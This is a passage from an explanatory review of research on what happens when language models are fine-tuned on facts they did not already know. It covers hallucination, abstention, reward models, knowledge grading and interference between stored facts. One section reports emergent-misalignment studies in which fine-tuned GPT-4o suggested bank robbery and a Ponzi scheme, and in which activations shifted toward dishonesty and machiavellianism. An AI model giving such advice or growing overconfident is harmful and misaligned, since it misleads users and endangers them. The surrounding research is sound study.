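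The control matters because a model might simply abstain more after seeing more abstentions. Here the number of abstentions was the same, and only their position differed. A developer who adds admissions of ignorance to a dataset without regard to what the model knows can therefore expect the model to withhold answers it has and still invent others.

A demonstrator's level of detail can generalise in the same way. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with biographies. A model trained on detailed biographies of people unfamiliar to it, such as Bridget Driscoll, an early victim of a motor accident, then writes a detailed biography of Edith Wilson that wrongly names Lyndon Johnson as her husband. A model trained on short biographies that leave out the unfamiliar details writes only that she was a former first lady, which is true.

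These results date from 2024 and come from a model that was already modest at the time, although the version that Kang and colleagues published in 2025 adds similar trivia results for Mistral 7B, another small open model. The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the experiments don't show how far the behaviour extends beyond those collections. They also don't resolve the points raised in the comments under Goldberg's note. Kang and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones.

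### When the scorer pays for guesses

The formula for the blind guess also works for reinforcement learning if we replace the loss with the negative reward. The best blind guess is then whatever earns the highest average reward on questions the model can't answer. Kang and colleagues compared two scoring schemes. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. One also deducted 3 points for abstaining, while the other deducted none.

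A model that answers with a probability p of being right can expect

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

points. If abstaining costs 3 points, answering is better whenever p is above zero. If abstaining is free, answering pays only when 5p − 3 is positive, which means that the model has to be more than 60 per cent sure.

| Chance of being right | Expected points for answering | Best choice if abstaining costs 3 | Best choice if abstaining is free |
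|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.5 | Answer | Abstain |
| 25% | −1.75 | Answer | Abstain |
| 60% | 0 | Answer | Either |
| 90% | +1.5 | Answer | Answer |

On unfamiliar questions, the trained models guessed at random if the scoring scheme had punished abstaining, and abstained if it had not. Both kinds of model favoured the right answer on familiar questions. The models had already learned to abstain sometimes before reinforcement learning began, so there were abstentions to reward.

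Developers often score long texts with a reward model, a second model that predicts how good an answer is. Its scores can also be blind guesses. Kang and colleagues trained some reward models to tell correct answers from false ones. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward model learned to rate unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones. When those examples were all false, it learned to rate unfamiliar answers as false.

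This suggested a way to make reinforcement learning more reliable. If a reward model learns from the answers of a better-informed model, it sees true statements that it can't verify and becomes too generous. If it learns from the answers of its own base model, the unfamiliar ones are mostly wrong, and it becomes cautious. Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches on biographies and on plots of books and films. The average share of true facts was:

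| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's own answers | 64% | 80% |

The cautious reward model achieved this without reducing the number of true facts, which stayed about the same or rose. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old television puppet show, the model with only supervised fine-tuning described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. After reinforcement learning with the cautious reward model, it described the show as a series of short films with puppets, which is much closer but still not quite right.

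### A later test on ordinary instructions

In ordinary fine-tuning data, a single answer often mixes things the model knows with things it doesn't. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore sorted individual claims. They took volunteers' answers to all sorts of prompts and asked the base model, Qwen3 4B, five questions about each factual claim, drawing two answers per question. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one.

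They then built three training sets with the same prompts, the same number of answers (1,777) and the same number of refusals (302). The factual claims in the answers were all known in one set, half known in another and all unknown in the third. After training, each model wrote biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims in the others |
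|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models had seen equally many refusals, but only the one whose training answers stayed within its knowledge refused often. This result fits the idea behind the blind guess. When the training answers contain only known claims, the refusals are the model's main examples of what to do when it lacks the facts. Once unknown claims are added to the answers, most such examples show somebody answering anyway. The result is hard to explain by factual forgetting, since a model that had lost facts would face more questions it should refuse.

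Blind guessing explains the direction of the change but not its size. Even if the model trained only on unknown claims treated all 2,079 examples as unfamiliar, it should have refused about 15 per cent of the time, because about 15 per cent of the examples were refusals. It refused less than 1 per cent of the biographies. Perhaps a request for a biography looked more like the prompts with answers than like those with refusals, in which case the guess wasn't entirely blind. The drop from 214 refusals to 13 also shows that unknown claims don't have to be in the majority to cause most of the damage.

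Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on one model and one dataset, and they couldn't hold answer length constant. The average number of claims per training answer fell from 16.5 in the set with only known claims to 12.6 in the set with only unknown ones. The most careful model was also less informative, with 2,679 supported claims across all the biographies, compared with 4,268 for the model trained on an even mixture.

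### Worse than a blind guess

A blind guess is calibrated if new questions resemble the training examples. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *How do language models learn facts?* that a model can do worse than a blind guess on people it has never encountered, and that this starts when the model begins to learn facts about other people.

Researchers trained a small language model, with 44 million parameters, from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The attributes couldn't be worked out from one another, and the wording varied from one biography to the next, so the model had to connect each name with that person's attributes.

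Early in training, the model learned how common each university or employer was, and gave everyone the same probabilities. This is the best a model can do without knowing anything about individuals. Its performance then plateaued, for longer when there were more people to learn about. During the plateau, the model developed the internal connections it needed to use a person's name when predicting their attributes. Finally, it began to learn which facts belonged to whom.

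At that point its predictions about people outside the training data became worse, because it put too much probability on particular wrong answers instead of following the general frequencies. Suppose there are 100 equally common universities. A model that gives each a probability of 1 per cent has an average loss of 4.61 on a new person. If it instead gives one university 50 per cent, without any more information about the person, that university is still right only one time in 100 and the average loss rises to 5.24.

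Zucchet and colleagues suggest that these errors may be a counterpart of accurate recall. In the training data, a name always determines a university, so learning to infer the university from the name improves every prediction the model has to make. It seems plausible that the model generalises this use of the name to new names, and so retrieves something even though it has stored nothing about the person.

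This also weakens the commenter's defence of full fine-tuning by comparison with pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues trained every parameter from scratch, on biographies that were true of their invented world, and the model still became overconfident about people it hadn't learned about. It was less confident about them than about the people it had learned about, so it distinguished the two groups. The training text was also unusually tidy. Real biographies sometimes mention that little is known about a person's early life, which might teach a model some restraint.

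### How far can a habit spread?

All of these experiments measure answers to factual questions before and after training. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in one field at a time, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

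Researchers can look for such changes inside the network. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as dishonesty or a tendency to hallucinate. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and reported that how far a model moves along such a direction during fine-tuning correlates closely with how strongly it then shows the trait. They proposed measuring training data in the same way to spot harmful datasets before using them.

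In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used persona vectors to study Qwen3.6-27B after training it on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They asked the fine-tuned models 50 neutral questions and compared their activations with those of the original model. The activations had shifted most towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and the shift grew as the training answers became more wrong. In a separate test on news items, the false training texts themselves scored higher than matching true texts on several traits, most of all hallucination.

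This is evidence that training on particular answers can make a model more overconfident in general. But the demonstrated answers in these studies were false, whereas "Solo" is a true answer that the model hasn't learned. The difference may be important, because when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught a model single false facts, it gave more misaligned answers the more strongly its activations still favoured the true version. The correlation across 12 facts was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The true title of an unknown film contradicts nothing the model has learned, so on this account training on it shouldn't make the model dishonest. It can still teach the model to supply titles for other films it hasn't learned about.

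## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on facts it did not know?

In 2023, Schulman and Goldberg argued, but did not test, that unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning data would teach a model to make things up. In April 2024, *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* reported that LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, answered questions best after fine-tuning on facts it knew, less well after a mixture, and worst after facts it didn't know. A month later, Gekhman and colleagues published a much more thorough test, in which they varied the share of unknown facts in steps and tracked the model through 50 passes over the data.

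### The experiment

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a public dataset built on Wikidata, a free collaborative database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, the triple of Paris, "located in" and France becomes the question "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". Gekhman and colleagues trained on 12 randomly chosen relations, including birthplaces, spouses, record labels and capital cities. They updated all the parameters of PaLM 2-S, the middle size of a model family that Google released in 2023.

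Each training set had 6,142 examples and the same mix of relations, so only the share of unknown facts differed. No subject or answer in the training sets appeared in the test set, so the model had to answer the test questions from what it had learned in pretraining. A fall in accuracy meant it was making worse use of that knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues used real facts, grading how well the model knew each one, because invented facts have drawbacks even though they are certain to be unknown. Teaching a model that Barack Obama was born in London contradicts something it already knows. Facts about made-up people avoid this, but they leave out the common case in which a model has learned about a real person but not where they were born.

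### Four grades of knowledge

The grading method is called SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. It sorts facts by the 170 greedy and sampled answers described earlier.

| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not considered | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not considered | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
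| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

For McGrew, the greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and "journalist" appeared only among the sampled answers, possibly as a lucky guess.

The grades at either end are more dependable than the ones in the middle. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, graded the same unaltered model, Qwen2-7B, twice. About 22 per cent of its MaybeKnown facts got a different grade the second time. Only 9 per cent of the HighlyKnown facts did, and none fell below MaybeKnown. PaLM 2-S never got more than 3.2 per cent of the Unknown test questions right after fine-tuning, so it seems to have lacked nearly all of those facts.

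### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate development questions peaked after five to ten passes over the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Stopping training at this peak is a standard precaution called early stopping. After 50 passes, the model had memorised every example, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen.

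A training set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, so lower accuracy could mean only that the model had less useful material to learn from. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the unknown examples and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, however, the models that had kept the unknown examples did worse, and the gap grew with the number of those examples. Long training alone did little damage, since the models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy between the peak and the last pass.

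A linear regression across all the mixtures and passes summarises the pattern:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the training set is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6 per cent. Once it has also memorised the unknown half, it should score about 36.4 per cent. The measured scores were 43.0 per cent at early stopping and 38.8 per cent after 50 passes, so the formula is over two points too low both times but predicts the size of the drop correctly. On average, memorising an unknown fact lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it.

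### Which facts make the best training data?

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the facts a model knows best are the safest to train on, using training sets each drawn from a single grade. The table gives percentage accuracy on all test questions and on those the original model had always answered correctly.

| Training examples | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
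|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown facts gave the best result. At early stopping, it produced 69.9 per cent accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions, compared with 60.1 per cent for fine-tuning on HighlyKnown facts. A model trained only on facts it can always recall apparently gets little practice at retrieving those it recalls only some of the time. WeaklyKnown facts also did damage in long training, though less than unknown facts did, so the harm doesn't begin abruptly where the model's knowledge ends.

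The most striking result, in the last column, is that the model got 44 per cent of the HighlyKnown questions wrong after memorising 6,142 facts it hadn't known. Before fine-tuning, it had answered these questions correctly in all ten greedy attempts. Gekhman and colleagues call the errors hallucinations with respect to the model's pre-existing knowledge, but they are cases of factual forgetting, not fabrication. The experiment doesn't show whether the model lost the facts or still stores them but gives different answers.

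The experiment also could not detect much extra fabrication. Gekhman and colleagues counted abstentions for the half-and-half mixture and found none, either at early stopping or after 50 passes. A model that already makes up an answer to every question it can't answer cannot do so more often. The experiment therefore supports Schulman's practical warning more directly than his account of how fabrication arises.

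Models can also forget some facts when the training data contains no new ones. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B only on MaybeKnown facts and then graded its knowledge again. About 9 per cent of the facts that had been HighlyKnown were now WeaklyKnown or Unknown, although none had fallen that far when they graded the unaltered model twice. For LLaMA3-8B, the figure was about 1 per cent. Training also improved the recall of some facts outside the training set. In Qwen2-7B, 3,618 facts went from WeaklyKnown or Unknown to HighlyKnown, which also never happened when the unaltered model was graded twice. Li and colleagues used the facts whose recall had improved for a second round of training, together with some HighlyKnown facts to limit forgetting, but this raised test accuracy only from 32.98 to 33.80 per cent.

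### Does the effect reach other kinds of question?

Gekhman and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models on seven relations missing from the training data, such as who founded a company or wrote a book. They had set aside 12, but dropped five that were too close to the training relations. For example, knowing where somebody was born might help a model answer where they died.

Unknown training facts lowered accuracy on these questions too. The coefficients were smaller, at +3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones, and the largest drop was about 6 percentage points, compared with 14 for the original relations. Learning where Benedict is located gives a model no information, true or false, about who founded an unrelated company, but both the unknown training examples and the new questions require a short factual answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had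 probably learned to give answers that its own knowledge doesn't support.

This is the generalisation Goldberg predicted, and the transfer across relations is the experiment's best evidence for it. That evidence isn't conclusive, because memorising thousands of new facts might also disturb stored facts of other kinds, and Kaplan and colleagues have since reinterpreted the whole effect as factual forgetting.

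The effect also has limits. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, repeated the comparison with two newer open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned on known or unknown facts from EntityQuestions and then tested on questions that resembled the training data less and less. These are the results for Llama at early stopping:

| Test questions | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts |
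|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions, same kind as in training | 40.3% | 28.3% |
| PopQA, another set of short factual questions | 32.6% | 28.2% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | 67.1% | 66.1% |

The gap is large on EntityQuestions and almost zero on MMLU. If the model had learned to ignore its knowledge in general, it would presumably have done worse on MMLU's exam questions too. What it learned seems specific to questions that resemble the training examples.

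### Replacing the answers with "I don't know"

Deleting the unknown examples removes the harm, but it also throws away a chance to show the model what to do when it lacks a fact. Gekhman and colleagues took the half-and-half training set and replaced the answer to every unknown question with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model then answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Converted into shares of all test questions, the results are:

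| Answers to the unknown training questions | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The model's abstentions were fairly well targeted. Abstaining at random would have left its accuracy on the remaining questions at about 43 per cent. Instead, relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers, though it also removed almost 7 right answers in every 100 questions. Only about a third of the test questions were graded Unknown, so the model also abstained on some questions whose answers it knew at least weakly.

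Long training did much less damage after relabelling, with accuracy on the answered questions staying at 61.8 per cent. This result would make sense if the harm came from a habit of answering without knowledge, but it fits the interference explanation equally well, because the relabelled set contains no new facts to memorise. Relabelling is also an early and simple version of abstention training, and it was tested on questions of the same kind as the training data.

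### How a stored fact can fail to come out

A model can fail to use a fact that is still stored in it. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) explains how fine-tuning might cause this. To answer "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", a model can draw on what it has stored about Wallock or take a shortcut and give a common occupation, such as "actor". The shortcut needs only the word "occupation", while recalling the stored fact also needs the name. A mechanism called attention determines how much each word contributes to the model's prediction.

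If the model has stored very little about Wallock, the word "occupation" predicts the demonstrated answer better than the name does, so training shifts attention away from the name and towards the type of question. The model uses the same attention weights for every question about somebody's occupation, so when it is later asked about a person it does know something about, it gives the name too little attention and produces the generic answer. Ghosal and colleagues prove this for a simplified one-layer network. Training on well-stored facts shifts attention back towards the name, and the model can still recall the most strongly stored facts even when the name gets little attention.

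They then tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with two training sets whose answers were all "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One set had questions about well-known subjects, such as which country Chrysler is from, and the other had questions about obscure ones, such as Wallock. The test questions all had other answers, so repeating an answer from training was always wrong. The model scored 44.5 per cent after training on the well-known subjects and 37.4 per cent after training on the obscure ones. It did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions either way, and the difference came from the less popular ones. After training on obscure subjects, it also attended less to the names, as the theory predicts.

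The harm occurred even though all the demonstrated answers were true. It also occurred in a separate simulation with a small model, where Ghosal and colleagues made sure that every fact had appeared in pretraining. Whether a fact is safe for fine-tuning therefore depends on how firmly the model has stored it, not just on whether it appeared in the pretraining text.

In their other experiments, training on the most popular half of a dataset matched or beat training on all of it. This seems to contradict the finding that HighlyKnown facts are second best, but half a dataset probably includes many facts that the model recalls only some of the time. A randomly chosen half did almost as well, so a moderate number of well-known facts may be enough to offset the obscure ones.

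If the facts are suppressed rather than erased, a different prompt might bring them back. Gong and colleagues put worked examples, each with known facts and a short piece of reasoning, before each test question. On EntityQuestions, this raised the score of the Llama model trained on unknown facts from 28.3 to 41.6 per cent, and the score of the one trained on known facts from 40.3 to 43.5. The gap shrank from 12 points to 2, so the model trained on unknown facts must still have had most of the knowledge it seemed to have lost. The comparison is somewhat generous, because Gong and colleagues tried three sets of worked examples and reported the one that worked best for that model. For models trained and tested on MMLU, worked examples sometimes widened the gap.

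### Training a model on its own mistakes

In *Learning or Self-aligning?* (February 2024), Ren, Cao and colleagues collected multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, and built three training sets for each model. The first had questions the model could already answer, with the right answers. The second had questions it got wrong, also with the right answers. The third had the same questions as the second, but gave the model's own wrong answers as correct. The table shows accuracy on exam questions from other fields, averaged over the four training fields.

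| Base model | Known questions, right answers | Unknown questions, right answers | Unknown questions, the model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 39.6% | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.1% | 37.2% | 49.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.1% | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.6% | 39.1% | 46.6% |

All four models did better after training on their own mistakes than after training on the corrections. Ren and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works best when it teaches a model how to respond without changing what it knows. However, the best training set usually mixed corrections with mistakes instead of matching the model's beliefs in every example.

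At least part of the result may have a simpler explanation. The option the model favoured was wrong on every question in the corrected set, so training on the corrections may have taught it to avoid its favoured option. That would lower its score on any multiple-choice exam, whether or not it had learned to guess. Open questions are less affected because they don't offer a short list of options.

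In another experiment, which bears more directly on the mismatch between demonstrator and model, Ren and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write out the knowledge needed for each corrected answer and added it to the training prompt. Average accuracy across three of the models rose from 35.6 to 42.8 per cent. This remedy follows from the argument about hidden information, since the model no longer had to produce an answer from information that only the demonstrator had.

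### Longer answers and larger models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, PaLM 2-S, partly because grading the dataset took more than 15 million model answers. They also left open whether their results apply to long texts, where it is harder to decide which facts are new to a model.

Later evidence on long answers mostly agrees with theirs, but the size of the effect varies. When Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on biographies, 58.3 per cent of its claims were correct after training on known material and 55.5 per cent after training on unknown material, a much smaller gap than for short answers. Becker and colleagues found a gap of more than 12 points. They sorted the training data claim by claim, whereas a biography that counts as known may still contain many details the model has never learned.

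Ren and colleagues' results at 70 billion parameters are the most informative about larger models, though the caveat about multiple choice applies. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) covers five Llama models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy rose as the training set grew from 60 to 240 questions and generally fell after that. With 1,920 questions, accuracy depended heavily on how well the model already knew the training facts.

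Gong and colleagues also tested a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They made facts "unknown" by inserting stray symbols into the names. Accuracy was 44.7 per cent with these names and 83.1 per cent with ordinary ones. But they tested each version of the model on the kind of names they had trained it on, so the difference may mostly reflect how hard the garbled names were to read. When prompted to remove the symbols and think step by step, the model scored 84.1 per cent.

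According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took these findings into account when fine-tuning the Llama 3 models and kept the training examples in line with what the models had learned in pretraining.

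## Do the new errors come from a habit of answering or from new facts disturbing old ones?

When a model memorises thousands of unfamiliar facts, it starts to get familiar ones wrong. Gekhman and colleagues suspected in 2024 that the model had learned to answer regardless of what it knows, as Schulman had predicted. In April 2026 Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues argued instead that the new facts damage similar old ones. If the cause is a habit, developers should change the demonstrated answers, for instance to "I don't know", but if new facts damage old ones, they can keep the answers and change how they train the model on them.

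### Three explanations

The habit explanation is that a model trained on enough answers it couldn't have known learns to rely less on its stored knowledge, even where it has some. If so, the subject of the unfamiliar facts shouldn't matter.

A second possibility is that the model runs out of capacity. A network has a limited number of parameters, so once it is nearly full, learning new facts overwrites old ones. If so, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of all kinds.

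The third explanation is interference. If a network stores facts about similar things in overlapping ways, training it on one fact also changes how it stores the others. New facts should then do the most damage to old facts that resemble them, and a fact about something unlike anything the model has seen should do almost none.

| Explanation | New facts about names that look familiar | New facts about random codes |
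|---|---|---|
| Habit of answering | Old facts suffer | Old facts suffer equally |
| Limited capacity | Old facts suffer as the number grows | Old facts suffer equally |
| Interference | Old facts suffer as the number grows | Old facts hardly suffer |

More than one of these could be at work, but the last column allows an experiment to tell interference from the other two.

### Reproducing the loss

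Kaplan and colleagues first repeated the 2024 experiment on open models (Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion). They trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions about four relations, including the country a place is in and the language of a written work. They then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts from the same relations.

The smallest model reached 93 per cent on these held-out facts within two passes over the data. As it then learned the unknown facts, its accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78 per cent. The same model trained only on known facts finished at 96 per cent. The two larger models fell to about 85 or 86 per cent, 11 or 12 points below the same models trained only on known facts.

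The models did worse on facts they had recalled only some of the time. In the smallest model, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64 to 43 per cent. Training on known facts alone also did harm, cutting accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16 per cent to 4 or 5, while training on a mixture of known and unknown facts left it at about 14. Training a model on facts it recalls easily may make its other facts harder to retrieve.

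### Invented towns and random codes

In the decisive experiment, Kaplan and colleagues made up facts that all answer the question "Which country is X located in?" In one version, X was a place name invented by recombining the tokens of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, X was a random code such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They paired both kinds with real countries, using each country about equally often, and trained on between a thousand and a million such facts.

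The model learned all the new facts in both versions, and it still got at least 90 per cent of the known training questions right. But when the subjects were invented names, its accuracy on held-out facts fell by several points even with few new facts, and by 39 points with a million. When the subjects were random codes, it fell by only 0 to 4 points at every scale. Replacing the answers, which were real countries, with invented country names or random labels made little difference. At a million facts, the drop was still 38 to 41 points with name-like subjects and about 4 with codes.

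In two intermediate versions, the researchers replaced one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of random code. Before fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) to measure how close the model's internal representations of each kind of subject were to those of real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

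| Subject of the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The forgetting therefore increases step by step with a similarity that was there before fine-tuning began.

This is strong evidence that limited capacity did not cause the losses, at least at this scale. However, the test may have used only a small part of the model's capacity. Picking one of 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million answers take less than 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion parameters. Capacity could still matter for a model with much less of it to spare.

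The habit explanation fits the evidence better if the habit is narrow. A model can easily tell a random code from a town, so it might learn to answer carelessly about codes and remain careful about towns. A narrow habit would also fit the graded losses, since it could carry over more readily to similar subjects. But if every example teaches the habit, it should be well established after a few thousand. It is hard to see why it would keep getting so much worse up to a million examples, whereas interference predicts this growth.

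### How Bergadena affects Milan

To explain why similarity should matter, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual recall as an associative memory, a store in which each subject retrieves an answer. Every subject x has a vector k_x, called its key, and every answer y has a vector u_y. The memory is a matrix W, which is the sum of one product for each stored fact:

W = Σ_x u_f(x) k_xᵀ

Here f(x) is the stored answer for x. To answer a question about x, the model computes a score for every candidate y and gives the one with the highest score:

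s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

When asked which country Milan is in, the model answers "Italy" because it scores Italy higher than Greece or any other country. The margin is the difference between Italy's score and the next highest.

Suppose training now adds the fact that Bergadena is in Greece. One training step changes the memory by

ΔW = η (u_Greece − ū) k_Bergadenaᵀ

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step raises the score of Greece for Bergadena, as intended. But the model uses the same matrix for Milan, so the score of any answer y for Milan changes as well:

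change in s_y(Milan) = η u_yᵀ(u_Greece − ū) × (k_Bergadenaᵀ k_Milan)

The first part depends on the answers and the second on how much the two keys overlap. Suppose Italy leads Greece by 2 points for Milan. Suppose also that learning about Bergadena raises Greece by 3 points relative to Italy for any subject whose key is identical to Bergadena's. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.8, Greece gains 2.4 points for Milan and overtakes Italy, so the model now places Milan in Greece. If the new subject is instead a code whose overlap with Milan is 0.1, Greece gains only 0.3 points and the model still places Milan in Italy.

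With many new facts, some push Milan towards Greece and others towards Peru or Japan, and the pushes partly cancel. What remains behaves like random noise in Milan's scores. Kaplan and colleagues summarise its strength by S, the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with Milan, and estimate the chance of forgetting as

Pr(forget Milan) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where m is Milan's margin, d is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and g is a function that falls as its input rises. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a wider margin. The margin may explain why shakily known facts suffered most.

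This is a simplified model, and Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. It predicts the right order when the number of facts is fixed. When the number varies, it can predict the wrong order if the measured similarities are taken literally. A million random codes with an average overlap of 0.45 give S a value of at least 200,000. For 10,000 invented names, S can't exceed 10,000, even if every name had the same key as Milan. The codes should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to all inputs and has little effect on recall.

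The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, but they change. When the model learned 10,000 invented names, its representations of the held-out subjects drifted by about 11 per cent on a measure based on cosine similarity. When it learned random codes instead, the drift stopped at about 5 per cent, which Kaplan and colleagues attribute to learning the question format. The held-out subjects' representations also became less similar to those of the invented names, so the new names seem to have displaced the old ones. This supports the general idea of interference, but the mechanism is more complicated than in the equation.

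### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If the damage comes from interference, a developer may be able to prevent it while still teaching the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues did this through self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and kept a frozen copy as the teacher. They then trained on the mixture of known and unknown facts with the loss

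L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_task is the ordinary imitation loss. L_distill measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and λ determines how much that counts. They also tried updating only some of the network's layers. Attention layers carry information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and hold much of the factual knowledge. For the smallest model, the results were:

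| Training | New facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, all layers | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation, all layers | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Known facts only, all layers | None to learn | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, the model learned nearly as many new facts as with standard training and fell about 2 points from the peak of 93 per cent. It still ended 5 points below the model trained only on known facts. In the larger models that gap was 2 to 3 points.

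Training only the attention layers protects old facts because the model learns hardly any new ones. This suits a developer who wants to change a model's style or format and doesn't need it to learn the facts in the demonstrations. Kaplan and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how reliable the method is. Their figures for the smallest model show that training all the attention layers' parameters works as well as training any one part of them. But in discussing the larger models, they write that training all the attention parameters is not enough, and that the same protection requires training only a single part.

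Methods that keep the parameters close to their earlier values worked much less well than self-distillation. The best of them, LoRA, left accuracy on held-out facts at 83.4 per cent. The associative memory suggests why. A limit on the parameters restricts harmful and harmless changes equally, while self-distillation acts on the answer scores, which the interference distorts. Restricting the self-distillation penalty to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked almost as well as using the whole vocabulary, but using 76 random tokens did not reduce forgetting.

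Both remedies also worked on more ordinary training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 86.9 per cent during standard training but ended at 79.5, compared with 85.2 with self-distillation and 86.0 with attention-only training. To measure how well each version followed instructions, another language model compared its answers with reference answers. The judging model chose the base model's answers 38.8 per cent of the time, rising to 50.5 after standard training, 52.3 after self-distillation and 47.2 after attention-only training.

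The test had only 229 factual questions and 200 instructions, and repeated ratings of the same base model differed by up to 2 points. Standard training also ended only 2.6 points below the model's starting score, so most of the 7.4-point drop reversed an improvement made earlier in training. The remedies seem to preserve that improvement with little or no loss of quality.

### Lost facts and facts never learned

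In Kaplan and colleagues' main results, the model had known all the held-out facts well. Their experiments are evidence against the idea that a habit of answering is the main cause of lost knowledge, but they don't test whether such a habit causes fabrication about things the model never knew.

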